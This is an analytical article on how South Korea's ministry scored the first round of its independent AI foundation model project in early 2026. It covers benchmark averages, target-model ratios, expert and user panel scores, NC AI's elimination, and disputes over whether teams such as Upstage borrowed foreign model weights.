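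A narrow lead can disappear when results from other testers are used. On HRM8K, LG reports 90.9 for K-EXAONE and SK Telecom reports 89.4 for A.X K1. But Wizwand's *Math on HRM8K* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists K-EXAONE at 89.1, which would put it just behind A.X K1. The same page lists Solar Open at 81.1 and Naver's 32B Think at 79.5, and a rerun is unlikely to reverse gaps of that size. Wizwand's *Instruction Following on Ko-IFEval* (2026) covers a Korean version of IFEval and lists the American model gpt-oss-120b twice, at 93.2 and 86.7, probably because the two entries used different settings. K-EXAONE's 91 falls between them, so whether it beats gpt-oss-120b depends on which entry is used.

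Some differences are also too small for the test to measure. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so K-EXAONE's 3.0-point lead over A.X K1 is less than one problem. For Korean tests, *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models* warns that a literal translation from English can change how hard a question is, or even what it tests. This affects comparisons with foreign models more than the ranking of Korean teams, which all face the same wording.

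An official evaluation can remove much of this uncertainty by running every model under the same settings. If the evaluators did this, their averages are more reliable than the table above, but the ministry has not published the settings either.

### What goes into an average

K-EXAONE's average of 72 depends heavily on the choice of tests and doesn't measure the share of users' requests it can handle. When LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0 in the summer of 2026, it compared the new model with the old one on 24 tests and gave the old one an average of 63.3. The old model's individual scores in LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* average 66.9, a discrepancy the company doesn't explain. Both figures are clearly below January's 72, although the old model's scores on the tests common to both lists had hardly changed. The new list had more of the tests on which it did poorly, such as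 fixing bugs in real software and handling a bank's customers.

The average gives every test the same weight, but points are harder to gain on some tests than on others. K-EXAONE is 7.2 points short of a perfect score on AIME, and closing that gap would add 0.11 points in the evaluation. On Humanity's Last Exam, it answers about one question in seven correctly. Doubling that score would be a considerable scientific achievement and would add 0.21 points, the same as raising CLIcK from 83.9 to 97.5. A team with a few weeks left before the deadline would do better to work on whichever test was easiest to improve.

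Because each test counted equally, abilities covered by more tests counted more. If the reconstructed list is right, Korean-language tests made up four-thirteenths of the component and programming tests one-thirteenth. The ministry may have wanted this, given the project's purpose, but the weighting isn't visible in the average.

K-EXAONE beats Qwen3-235B on seven of the 13 tests and loses on six, yet its average is 2.6 points higher. Most of this lead comes from one test, the telecom part of τ²-Bench, where K-EXAONE scores 73.5 and Qwen3-235B scores 45.6. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points, and LG's 104% falls to a little under 101%.

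Counting first places avoids this problem, because a win by 28 points counts the same as a win by half a point. But it throws away the size of every difference. The two methods can even name different winners, as in this invented case:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | First places | Average | Points out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 81 | 92 | 20 | 3 | 69.25 | 13.85 |
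| Model B | 82 | 79 | 90 | 50 | 1 | 75.25 | 15.05 |

Model A scores two points higher than Model B on three of the four tests, which may be just noise. Model B scores 30 points higher on the fourth, so its average is six points higher. Under the ministry's rule, B would finish 1.2 points ahead. B would also be the better choice for most uses, unless the fourth test measured something the user didn't need.

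Counting first places can also mislead when five teams compete. If different rivals won each test, a model that came second on all of them could have the highest average without a single first place. LG claimed both the most first places and the highest average, which avoids this ambiguity. If both claims are true, its lead didn't come from one lucky test, and the unconfirmed "10 of 13" is more informative than the ministry's 14.4.

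### Questions the models may have seen

Nearly all of these tests are public, and developers train their models on enormous amounts of web text. If a question and its answer appear in the training data, a model can reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems, even if its developers did not intend to cheat. The 2025 AIME took place in February 2025, months before the five teams began training, and solutions appeared online soon afterwards. SK Telecom says it considered such contamination when choosing and designing some of its tests, particularly those for Korean and instruction following.

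The 2026 AIME offers a good check on whether memorised answers inflated K-EXAONE's mathematics score. It took place in February 2026, after LG had released the model, so K-EXAONE can't have seen its problems in training. LG's later table gives the model 92.2 on the 2026 papers and 92.8 on the 2025 papers. If memorisation had inflated the 2025 score much, the 2026 score should have been clearly lower. The figures are LG's own, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test. The same check isn't possible for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which don't have new editions every year.

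A developer can also train a model for a type of test without using any of its questions. LG's earlier model, EXAONE 4.0, scored 84.7 on IFEval, an instruction-following test with familiar conditions, but only 36.0 on IFBench, which has newer ones. It had apparently learned to satisfy the usual conditions better than to follow instructions in general. K-EXAONE scored 67.3 on IFBench after LG gave it practice on instructions that a program could check. SK Telecom devoted its whole reinforcement-learning stage, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers, to following instructions. Its model, A.X K1, then scored 64.7 on IFBench, more than 20 points above the two larger-budget Chinese models in SK Telecom's comparison, but scored below both on IFEval. Such training may well produce a model that follows instructions better, but it may also produce one that is good at the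 kinds of conditions a program can check, which is not enough for a user who asks for a tactful letter to a customer.

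## The NIA tests and the comparison with each team's chosen target

The other 20 benchmark points came from two components worth 10 points each. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) ran its own test, and the evaluators compared each model with a foreign model that its developer chose. The best teams scored 9.2 on the NIA test and 10.0 on the comparison, far better than they did on the 13 common tests.

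### The agency's own test

The NIA benchmark covered mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, reliability and safety. NIA worked with the Korean AI Safety Institute on reliability and safety. LG AI Research and SK Telecom tied for first place with 9.2 points, a result SK Telecom also announced. Digital Today's account of the ministry's release lists the areas tested but gives no sample questions, area weights or scoring rule.

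If NIA awarded points in proportion to marks, as the evaluators apparently did for the common tests, both teams earned about 92% of the marks. LG's average on the common tests was 72%, so the NIA questions were probably easier for these models.

The tie is also a little surprising, because LG reported a score of 53.5 for its model on the long-text test AA-LCR, while SK Telecom reported 36.0. If NIA's long texts had been as hard as AA-LCR's and each of the five areas had been worth two points, LG would have scored about a third of a point more than SK Telecom on long texts. SK Telecom may have made up the difference in other areas, or NIA may have used shorter texts. NIA had a reason to keep them short, because NC AI's VAETKI can process only 32K tokens at once.

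The safety questions may also have raised the scores. In a typical safety test, testers send the model harmful requests, such as asking for help with fraud, and measure the share of safe answers. A model can answer safely by refusing, which is easier than solving a competition problem. On its in-house safety test, LG AI Research reported scores of 96.2 for K-EXAONE and 92.5 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 66.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

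The ministry had little experience with such tests, having published its first safety evaluation of a Korean model on 29 December 2025, a day before the five teams presented their entries. According to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025), the ministry used its own tools to test a Kakao model, Kanana Essence 1.5, which scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3. Both rivals dated from 2024. The five teams may have faced different questions.

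### Whether the questions were secret

NIA probably kept its first-round questions secret, since a test written for a competition is much less useful once the competitors can read it. The ministry's description of the first round doesn't make clear whether NIA did. *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026) calls the NIA evaluation "confidential", but the article covers the second round, in August 2026.

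Secrecy protects a test against memorised answers. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, by Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, lists memorisation among the weaknesses of fixed test sets, along with developers' tendency to tune models to the details of a particular data set. Six of the seven researchers work at LG AI Research, so the winning company knew these problems well.

Keeping the questions secret is less effective against that kind of tuning, because a team that knows the subjects can practise on similar material. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* states that LG used data from NIA after pre-training to improve the model's Korean. That data may not have resembled the test, and LG's rivals could also use NIA data.

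Whether the test questions stay secret also depends on how the agency runs the test. If it sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can keep them for the next round. The agency can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model itself, which NIA could have done because all five teams released their weights.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from verifying the 9.2. They can rerun a public test such as AIME, but they can't check a test they have never seen for wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

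### The models the teams aimed at

For the global individual benchmarks, the evaluators used five tests to compare each model with its team's "global target model". According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung argued at the briefing on 15 January that a common set of tests could not assess all the models fairly, because the project allowed each consortium to build its own kind. The ministry and the teams therefore agreed to add individual tests.

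Naver Cloud had the most to gain from this. Digital Today reported before the results that the company called 8B Omni its main model for the project, and written tests don't measure how well that model handles images and sound. Ryu's explanation suggests that the five tests, as well as the target, could differ from team to team.

The reports of the ministry's announcement don't name the targets. Three of the teams, however, published comparisons that suggest likely candidates:

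- **LG AI Research** compared K-EXAONE with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B in the December presentation where it announced 104% of its target, as The Asia Business Daily reported. LG's technical report adds the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2.
- **SK Telecom** compared A.X K1 with two Chinese models, the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and the smaller GLM-4.6, in the press release for its technical report, SK Telecom (2026). It put A.X K1 at 102% of DeepSeek-V3.1 in mathematics. In programming, Digital Today gives 109% for tasks in English and 110% for tasks in Korean.
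- **Upstage** chose DeepSeek's R1-0528 for its publicity. Solar Open reached 110% of that model's performance in Korean, 103% in English and 106% in Japanese at 15% of its size, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*.

None of these targets is certain, because a company can advertise a comparison with one model and have another as its official target. But all of the candidates are open-weight models. LG AI Research describes its comparison models as the best open-weight models in their class, and acknowledges in its technical report that closed models, which their developers don't release for download, were ahead. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, seven months before Solar Open. If it was Upstage's official target, it was too old for the ministry's 95% goal, which covers only models from the past six months.

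### How much the choice of tests matters

SK Telecom's results show how much the ratio can vary even when the target stays the same. The scores in the table come from AlphaNeural's page *A.X K1*, which reproduces SK Telecom's results. SciCode consists of programming tasks from scientific research.

| Test | A.X K1 | As a share of DeepSeek-V3.1 | As a share of GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 64.7 | 156% | 149% |
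| τ²-Bench, telecom part (customer service) | 58.1 | 155% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 75.8 | 109% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.8 | 102% | 104% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.4 | 95% | 93% |
| SciCode | 32.4 | 83% | 84% |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 36.0 | 68% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 8.6 | 66% | 65% |

A.X K1's average ratio to DeepSeek-V3.1 is 123% on the five most favourable of these tests and 83% on the five least favourable. The result also depends on the rival model. On the customer-service test, A.X K1 is far ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 but clearly behind GLM-4.6.

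Only LG and Upstage received the top score of 10.0 for this component, so SK Telecom scored lower. If its target had been DeepSeek-V3.1 and the tests had covered only mathematics and programming, it should also have scored 10.0. The evaluators probably used a wider range of tests or a stronger target, or measured lower scores than the company had.

### Full marks for reaching the target

The ministry's published results don't include the formula that turned a ratio into points. The tie at exactly 10.0 suggests that a team got full marks for matching its target and nothing extra for beating it. Without such a limit, two teams with different models, and probably different targets, would be unlikely to tie at the maximum. Ryu's comments fit this reading. According to Inven Global, he told reporters that some companies, including LG, had reached 100% or more of their chosen targets' performance.

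As a hypothetical example, suppose three teams take the same five tests, and each team gets 10 points for matching its target's average and proportionally fewer for falling short.

| Team | Its own average | Its target's average | Ratio | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 80 | 95% | 9.5 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 125% | 10.0 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 102% | 10.0 |

Team A has the best model but receives the fewest points. Teams B and C tie, although B's average is 14 points higher. If A had named the weaker rival, it would have gained half a point and also received 10.0 with the same model. To gain half a point on the common benchmarks, a team would have to raise its average on all 13 tests by 2.5 points.

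A rule like this encourages teams to name a target they are sure to reach. The ten outside specialists may have discouraged this, because they also judged each team's strategy and could have deducted more points for an easy goal than the team gained here. The possible gain is also small, since a team that reached 90% of a very strong target would still get 9 points under the rule in the example.

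### Ryu's answer to the charge of favouritism

Ryu acknowledged concerns that individual tests might favour certain companies, but said that the teams had agreed to the tests and that a check had found no such effect. Reports of the briefing don't describe the check.

The teams' agreement doesn't show that the targets were equally hard to reach. A convincing check would compare all five models with the same set of foreign models and see whether the teams' ranking changed. Because the five entries and the likely targets are all open-weight, outsiders could do this if the ministry published the targets and the tests.

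Ryu acknowledged a remaining gap to the very best models in the same answer in which he spoke of 100% or more. The two statements are compatible because a team could choose a target well below the best. LG and Upstage received full marks on this component for meeting the targets they had chosen.

The ministry dropped the comparison in the second round. All 40 benchmark points then came from a larger NIA test and an index compiled by the private testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026).

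### LG's 33.6 points

LG's three scores add up to its published benchmark total, which The Korea Times also gives:

9.2 (NIA) + 14.4 (common) + 10.0 (individual) = 33.6 out of 40

LG's score of 14.4 is its average of 72 converted to a 20-point scale. LG came first or tied for first in every part, so no other team could have had a higher benchmark total.

The common benchmarks were the only component of the evaluation in which LG, the leader, was far from full marks. LG missed 6.4 of the 40 points, 5.6 of them on the common benchmarks. It lost less than one point on the NIA benchmark, about a tenth of the points from the expert panel, and none from the users.

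K-EXAONE's 14.4 out of 20 on the common benchmarks was not a weak score. If the list of 13 reconstructed earlier is right, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B would each have earned about 13.9. A small lead over such models can still earn 10 out of 10 on the individual benchmarks, because they measure only whether a model has caught up with its rival. Scores on the common benchmarks are lower because they depend on the number of correct answers, and some of the questions are ones that almost no model can solve.

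The scales also affect how much each component can influence the ranking. When strong teams all score close to the maximum, a component can separate them from weak teams but hardly from each other. NC AI had a low benchmark score, according to Digital Today, so the tests distinguished between teams at the lower end. LG and SK Telecom tied on the NIA benchmark, so LG's overall benchmark lead over SK Telecom in January came entirely from the other two components, with about 1.2 points from the common tests, if SK Telecom's own figures are a fair guide, and an unknown amount from the individual ones. The second-round version of the NIA benchmark separated the teams little more, with a best score of 13.4 out of 15 and an average of 13.05, according to Money Today.

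## The expert and user panels, and the final totals

Ten outside specialists awarded up to 35 of the other 60 points, and 49 professional AI users awarded up to 25. LG AI Research came first with both groups, as it had on the benchmarks, and finished with 90.2 points. The five teams averaged 79.7.

### What the ten specialists judged

The specialists came from companies, universities and research institutes. According to Digital Today, they judged each team's strategy and technology, its results and further plans, and its expected contribution to the wider AI industry. They worked mainly from the teams' published technical reports and log files from the training of the models.

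Log files are useful evidence because they are harder to embellish than a report. A training log typically records the model's prediction error after each batch of text, usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. An untrained model with K-EXAONE's vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens gives the correct token a probability of roughly 1 in 150,000, so its error starts near ln(150,000), or 11.9. A well-trained model's error is closer to 2. A log that started near 2 would suggest that the developer had begun with someone else's trained weights. The panel used the reports and logs to assess the teams' technical ability and independence.

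LG scored 31.6 of 35 points, and the five-team average was 28.56. The other four teams therefore averaged 27.8, a calculated figure that the ministry did not publish:

(5 × 28.56 − 31.6) ÷ 4 = 27.8

In a briefing published by Digital Today, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung described the expert assessment as "ultimately an objective performance evaluation". That overstates its objectivity, because the specialists could check a team's results against its logs but could only estimate whether its plans would work and whether other companies would benefit.

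The split of the panel's 35 points in January is uncertain. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists the second-round split as 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact. It also reports that the ministry raised an allocation from 10 points to 15 after the first round, in response to calls for stricter checks on independence and more weight on usefulness. If that allocation was for wider impact, one of the other two must have fallen from 15 to 10, because the panel had 35 points in both rounds.

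Little is known about why the specialists preferred LG. Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated* attributes LG's high marks to its training on specialist data from fields such as biology, chemistry and manufacturing, but doesn't quote a panel member. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said evaluators had criticized Upstage for not crediting open-source models and had made a similar complaint about SK Telecom. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), he added that the evaluators' scores reflected all the issues raised. A team could therefore lose points over its use of other developers' work even if it met the independence requirement.

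The ministry also had to find ten specialists without ties to the competitors, which can't have been easy when the consortia already included Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) quotes an unnamed expert who suspected that conflicts of interest had kept the people who knew most about building models off the second-round panel. The same problem would have affected the first-round panel. Excluding such people is still right when large state subsidies are at stake, but it makes the panel's written reasons more important, and the ministry released only brief remarks.

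A team's expert score also depends on how the ten specialists' marks are combined. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) explains that in the second round, the ministry discarded the highest and lowest marks for each team and averaged the rest. If one specialist marked a team 10 points lower than the others did, that mark would lower a plain average by a full point but would have no effect on the trimmed one. Accounts of the January results don't mention which method the ministry used.

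### The users and the websites

The 49 users tried websites that ran on the five teams' models and judged how useful each model would be in practice and how cheaply it would run. Ryu explained the purpose at the briefing, saying that a model with many parameters isn't necessarily good and that a small one can work efficiently in industry.

LG received all 25 points in the user assessment. The five-team average was 20.76, so the other four averaged 19.7. LG led them by 5.3 points, compared with 3.8 in the expert assessment, although the users had 10 fewer points to award.

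A website is an imperfect way to test a model because its builder writes the model's standing instructions, decides whether it can search the web, and designs the page. Two websites that use the same model can therefore give visitors quite different impressions. Park Seung-hee, a vice president at the Korean data company Nara Knowledge Information, made this point about the later rounds in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Park wanted evaluators to record which version of the model and which surrounding system they had tested, so that others could repeat the test.

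Visitors to a website can see how fast an answer appears but not how many chips produced it, so the users must have judged running costs from someone else's figures or guessed from the size of the model. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued in the same article that usability should be measured in reproducible figures, such as response delay and the cost of serving a model, rather than by a vote on impressions. That method is better, at least for cost. The evaluators could have run all five models on the same chips, given them the same thousand requests and compared the costs.

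Forty-nine users are enough to detect a large difference between models but not a small one. Suppose each user rated each model from 1 to 5, and individual ratings typically differed from a model's average by 0.8. The random error in that average would be about 0.8 ÷ √49, or 0.11, which is about 0.6 points on the 25-point scale. Under these assumptions, a 5.3-point lead is far too large to be due to chance, though chance could easily produce a half-point gap between two of the other teams.

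### What a perfect score implies

A perfect average from 49 people is hard to get. If five out of five was worth 25 points, a single user who gave LG a four would have lowered its score to 24.9. If each user answered ten questions, LG could have received at most four fours among the 490 ratings and still had a score that rounded to 25.0.

Such agreement would be extraordinary, especially about cost, because nearly every user would have had to give K-EXAONE full marks even though it was not the cheapest model to run. It uses about twice as many weights for each token as Upstage's Solar Open or NC AI's VAETKI, and needs more than twice as much memory as either. It may well have been the best value, though, once users took the quality of its answers into account.

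The second round makes a literal reading even less likely. The ministry again used 49 professional users, who rated newer models from 1 to 5. It stressed that this was an absolute rating, not a comparison between teams. The users gave the best team, SK Telecom, 11.6 of 15 points (77%), and the average was 10.53 (70%). In January, the best score was 100% and the average was 83%. A different scoring method is the simplest explanation, although the users may have become stricter in seven months or the websites may have been worse.

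The most likely method is that the ministry gave the best team full marks and the others a proportional share. An example with invented ratings shows the effect:

| | Average rating out of 5 | Points if 5 out of 5 earns 25 | Points if the best team earns 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG | 3.90 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Mean of the other four | 3.07 | 15.4 | 19.7 |
| Gap | 0.83 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The proportional rule would widen LG's lead over its average rival by 1.2 points, even if users' opinions stayed the same. It would also explain how LG got a perfect score with a good but not perfect rating.

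Other methods could also produce a perfect score. The ministry might have used broad grades and given full marks to any model in the top grade. It probably didn't award a fixed whole number of points for each place, such as 25 for first and 23 for second, because the five scores add up to 103.8. Whichever method it used, the 25 is good evidence that the users preferred LG's model to the others, but poor evidence that they had no complaints about it.

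### How the totals break down

LG's total is the sum of its three scores, which The Korea Times also reports:

33.6 (benchmarks) + 31.6 (experts) + 25.0 (users) = 90.2

The ministry published the average total and the average for each panel, but not the benchmark average. Subtraction gives it:

79.7 − 28.56 − 20.76 = 30.38

This figure could be off by about 0.05 because the ministry rounded 79.7 to one decimal place. An asterisk in the table marks figures that were calculated rather than published.

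| Component | Maximum | LG | Five-team average | LG's lead over the average | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | 30.38* | 3.2* | 29.6* |
| Experts | 35 | 31.6 | 28.56 | 3.0* | 27.8* |
| Users | 25 | 25.0 | 20.76 | 4.2* | 19.7* |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 | 10.5* | 77.1* |

User scores made up a quarter of the points but account for 40% of LG's lead over the average, while benchmarks made up 40% of the points and account for 31% of the lead. If the ministry did scale the user scores to the best team, part of LG's winning margin came from that scaling.

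LG had the highest score in all three components, so it would have won under any weighting, even one that ignored both panels. The weights could affect only the size of its lead and the order of the teams behind it.

The average includes LG's score, so it slightly overstates how well the other teams did. LG led the mean of its four rivals by 13.1 points, with 4.0 from the benchmarks, 3.8 from the experts and 5.3 from the users.

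### The places behind LG

The ministry put LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom and Upstage in the top four on combined scores, which left NC AI fifth. It did not publish the order of the three teams behind LG. News reports in English tend to list the four alphabetically, as here, so Naver Cloud's position in the list doesn't mean it came second.

The component results don't determine the order either. SK Telecom and Upstage each tied with LG on one benchmark component, but those components were together worth only 20 points. Naver Cloud didn't get the top score in any published component, but it could still have come second overall by doing well in all of them.

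The published averages set some limits. The second-placed team must have scored at least 77.1, the mean of the four teams behind LG, so LG won by at most 13.1 points. NC AI can't have scored more than 77.1. Within these limits, very different contests are possible. Both of the invented sets of scores below fit the published total for LG and the published average:

| Place | A close race for first | A close race to avoid last |
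|---|---|---|
| 1. LG AI Research | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| 2. | 89.0 | 79.0 |
| 3. | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 4. | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| 5. NC AI | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Average | 79.7 | 79.7 |

In the first case, LG wins by 1.2 points and NC AI is 13.3 points short of fourth place, a gap that even a perfect score from the users might not have closed. In the second, LG wins by 11.2 points and NC AI is only 3.3 points short, so slightly higher panel scores could have saved it from elimination.

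### Why the ministry dropped NC AI

Accounts differ on why NC AI was eliminated. Digital Today reports in its introduction to Ryu's questions and answers that NC AI failed to clear a benchmark threshold, and its report on the results mentions a low benchmark score. But Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round* attributes the elimination to NC AI's combined benchmark, expert and user scores, and Asia Business Daily reports that NC AI was the only team the ministry would have dropped on scores alone.

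The combined total is a better explanation than the threshold. Digital Today attributes the ranking by combined score to the ministry, but it mentions the threshold only in the reporter's introduction and gives no number for it. The ministry had also planned from the start to drop one team per round, which required only a ranking. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether a minimum score had existed from the beginning. In Inven Global's transcript, Ryu talked about the project's goals and companies that might re-enter, but did not answer the question.

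The two accounts are partly compatible, since a low benchmark score would have lowered NC AI's total. A low score would not be surprising, given VAETKI's short training and context length. Jie notes that the ministry did not disclose the team's scores, so how much the panels added to NC AI's deficit is unknown.

NC AI could have applied for the vacant fourth place, but within three days it said it was not considering this, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry told the newspaper that eliminated companies had little incentive to try again, since they would have to commit staff and money to compete with three teams already ahead.

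### The scores the ministry kept back

Ryu promised at the briefing to disclose the criteria and the process, but not individual companies' scores. Each company would learn its own result and the reasons for it, according to Asia Business Daily.

The ministry's worry that published scores could harm the companies is reasonable. The teams sell AI to businesses, and a customer comparing two of them might treat a one-point gap in a government ranking as proof that one is better. But the ministry had already published LG's score in every component, along with the averages. LG got most of the publicity, while NC AI was known to have finished last, without a published score that might have shown it had come close.

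In August 2026 the ministry recognised part of this problem. It said that naming the first-round leaders had brought those companies more recognition than their scores justified and might have stigmatised the others, Money Today reports. It first responded by publishing even less about the second round. After protests, it released every team's second-round total on 27 August.

For the first round, outsiders can't check who came second, how close NC AI came to advancing, or whether the panels changed the ranking from the benchmarks alone. They also can't tell how much the ten specialists disagreed. An average of 28 could mean that all ten gave a team about 28, or that half gave it 33 and half gave it 23. In the second case, a different choice of specialists might have changed the team's rank.

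Several of the gaps concern procedure. *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot* (Park, 2026) reports a request for nine undisclosed items from the second round, including the formulas for converting scores, the rules on conflicts of interest, and whether the users knew which company had made each model. These three questions also apply to January. The last is particularly relevant because LG announced its first place on the common benchmarks four days before the results. If the users were still testing then and could see the companies' names, the announcement may have influenced them. The ministry could rule this out by publishing the test dates and a description of the websites, without revealing any company's score.

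The eliminated teams could object within ten days, but they didn't have the full results. Without its rivals' scores, NC AI could dispute its own marks but couldn't show that the specialists had treated similar plans differently, or work out whether a successful objection would have lifted it into fourth place.

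## The independence requirement and the removal of Naver Cloud

The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because parts of its entry used weights that another company had trained. Naver scored among the top four, but that could not make up for this. Outsiders also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of borrowing from Chinese developers. The ministry criticised both companies but let them advance.

### Three sides of independence

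The project notice called for a model "domestically developed from design to pre-training" that raised no licensing problems with other companies' models, as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. When the ministry announced the results, it said it had judged independence from technical, policy and ethical perspectives, according to The Korea Times.

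On the technical side, a team has to design its own model and train it from beginning to end. It may use open-source tools, but it must initialise the weights, which means setting them to fresh, mostly random values before training.

As a matter of policy, the independence requirement means that no outside company should ever be able to use a licence to restrict what Koreans do with the model. The government wanted to be ready in case an American or Chinese company suddenly raised its fees or withdrew permission to use its model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*.

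On the ethical side, a team must disclose what it used and follow the licences of open-source work. These licences usually let anyone reuse the work if they credit its makers.

A team can fail the technical test without doing anything improper, for example by slightly retraining a freely licensed foreign model and crediting its maker. A team that trains its own weights but leaves out a credit passes the technical test, though it has committed an ethical fault.

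### Borrowing a design or borrowing weights

A developer can borrow from an existing model in several ways, which differ in how much of the training the developer still has to do. Suppose one weight in a foreign model has the value 0.80 after training.

- If the developer borrows only the design, it copies the number and arrangement of the layers but starts the weight at a random value, such as 0.01. Training might then take it to −0.35.
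- If the developer retrains the borrowed weights, it starts at 0.80 and might finish at 0.78.
- If the developer freezes the borrowed weights, it keeps the 0.80 and trains only the parts around it.

A model's weights store what it has learned, so a developer that starts from trained weights saves most of the cost. Borrowing only the design saves some experimentation, but the developer still has to do all the training. The ministry's technical condition allows teams to borrow a design but not trained weights. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that a team could use an open-source model but had to clear out the weights and fill them again with its own data, according to Digital Today.

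### The accusation against Upstage

The first dispute began around the turn of the year and concerned Upstage's Solar Open. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports the charge without naming the accuser, who pointed out that Solar Open's architecture and normalisation weights resembled those of GLM-4.5 Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Normalisation weights are a small group of weights that keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size.

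Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session in Gangnam, Seoul. It released its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A model that starts from random weights predicts text very badly in its first checkpoints and improves gradually, whereas a disguised copy of a finished model would predict well from the start.

The accuser then apologised publicly, conceding that similar normalisation weights could not support the conclusion and that they had made the accusation without verifying it. The Asia Business Daily attributes the mistake to misinterpreted statistics.

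### Why unrelated models can look alike

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1, or 100%, if one list is a scaled-up copy of the other. It is close to 0 for long lists of unrelated numbers that are as often negative as positive.

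Normalisation weights are rarely negative. At several points in each layer, the model rescales a token's numbers to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a normalisation weight. Developers normally start these weights at 1 rather than at random values, and they usually stay positive during training. Here are two invented lists from unrelated models:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
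|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Product | 1.32 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

The products add up to 4.00, and each list has a length of √4.10, so the cosine similarity is 4.00 ÷ 4.10, or 97.6%. The similarity is this high only because all eight numbers are near 1, so it is not proof of copying.

The Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's average before making the same calculation. Both averages here are 1.0, which leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1). The products are now 0.02, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.02, which add up to zero, so the correlation is also zero. Knowing which weights are large in model A doesn't help predict which are large in model B.

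Longer lists don't solve the problem. If two unrelated lists have the same average and their entries typically differ from it by 10%, their cosine similarity will be about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1²), or 99%. Most other weights in a model are scattered around zero, and the test works much better for them. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 such weights would typically have a similarity between about −2% and 2%, so 99% would be very strong evidence of a common origin.

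Upstage deliberately kept Solar Open's routing close to that of GLM-4.5, so the architectures are similar, but this does not amount to reusing GLM-4.5's weights. The *Solar Open Technical Report*, dated three days after the public session, also lists differences. For example, GLM-4.5 begins with layers that have no experts, while Solar Open has experts in every layer.

### Code without weights

Upstage also faced a claim about its inference code, the program that loads a finished model's weights and calculates its answers. AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026) reports that industry observers had noticed similarities with Zhipu AI's code. SK Telecom faced a similar claim about code from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. AJP doesn't name who made either claim. The apology to Upstage concerned the comparison of weights, not the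 code.

The two companies defended the use of such code, arguing that inference code is separate from the model, makes the model easier for others to run, and has no effect on its training or ability. AJP reports that the code Upstage used was under the MIT licence and SK Telecom's was under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow commercial use if the user credits the source.

As the companies said, inference code contains no learned weights, but it partly reflects the model's design because it has to carry out the model's calculations in the right order. If code written for a DeepSeek model can run A.X K1 with few changes, the two models must be built in a similar way. A.X K1 does use DeepSeek's method of compressing stored keys and values.

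Ryu told reporters that the ministry had checked the technical reports of the four teams other than Naver and found that all four had designed their own models and trained their own weights. Evaluators had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their sources. According to the transcript published by Inven Global, the experts broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a technical defect that should decide whether a team passed. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's director general for AI policy, had indicated that the criticism could still lower a team's expert score.

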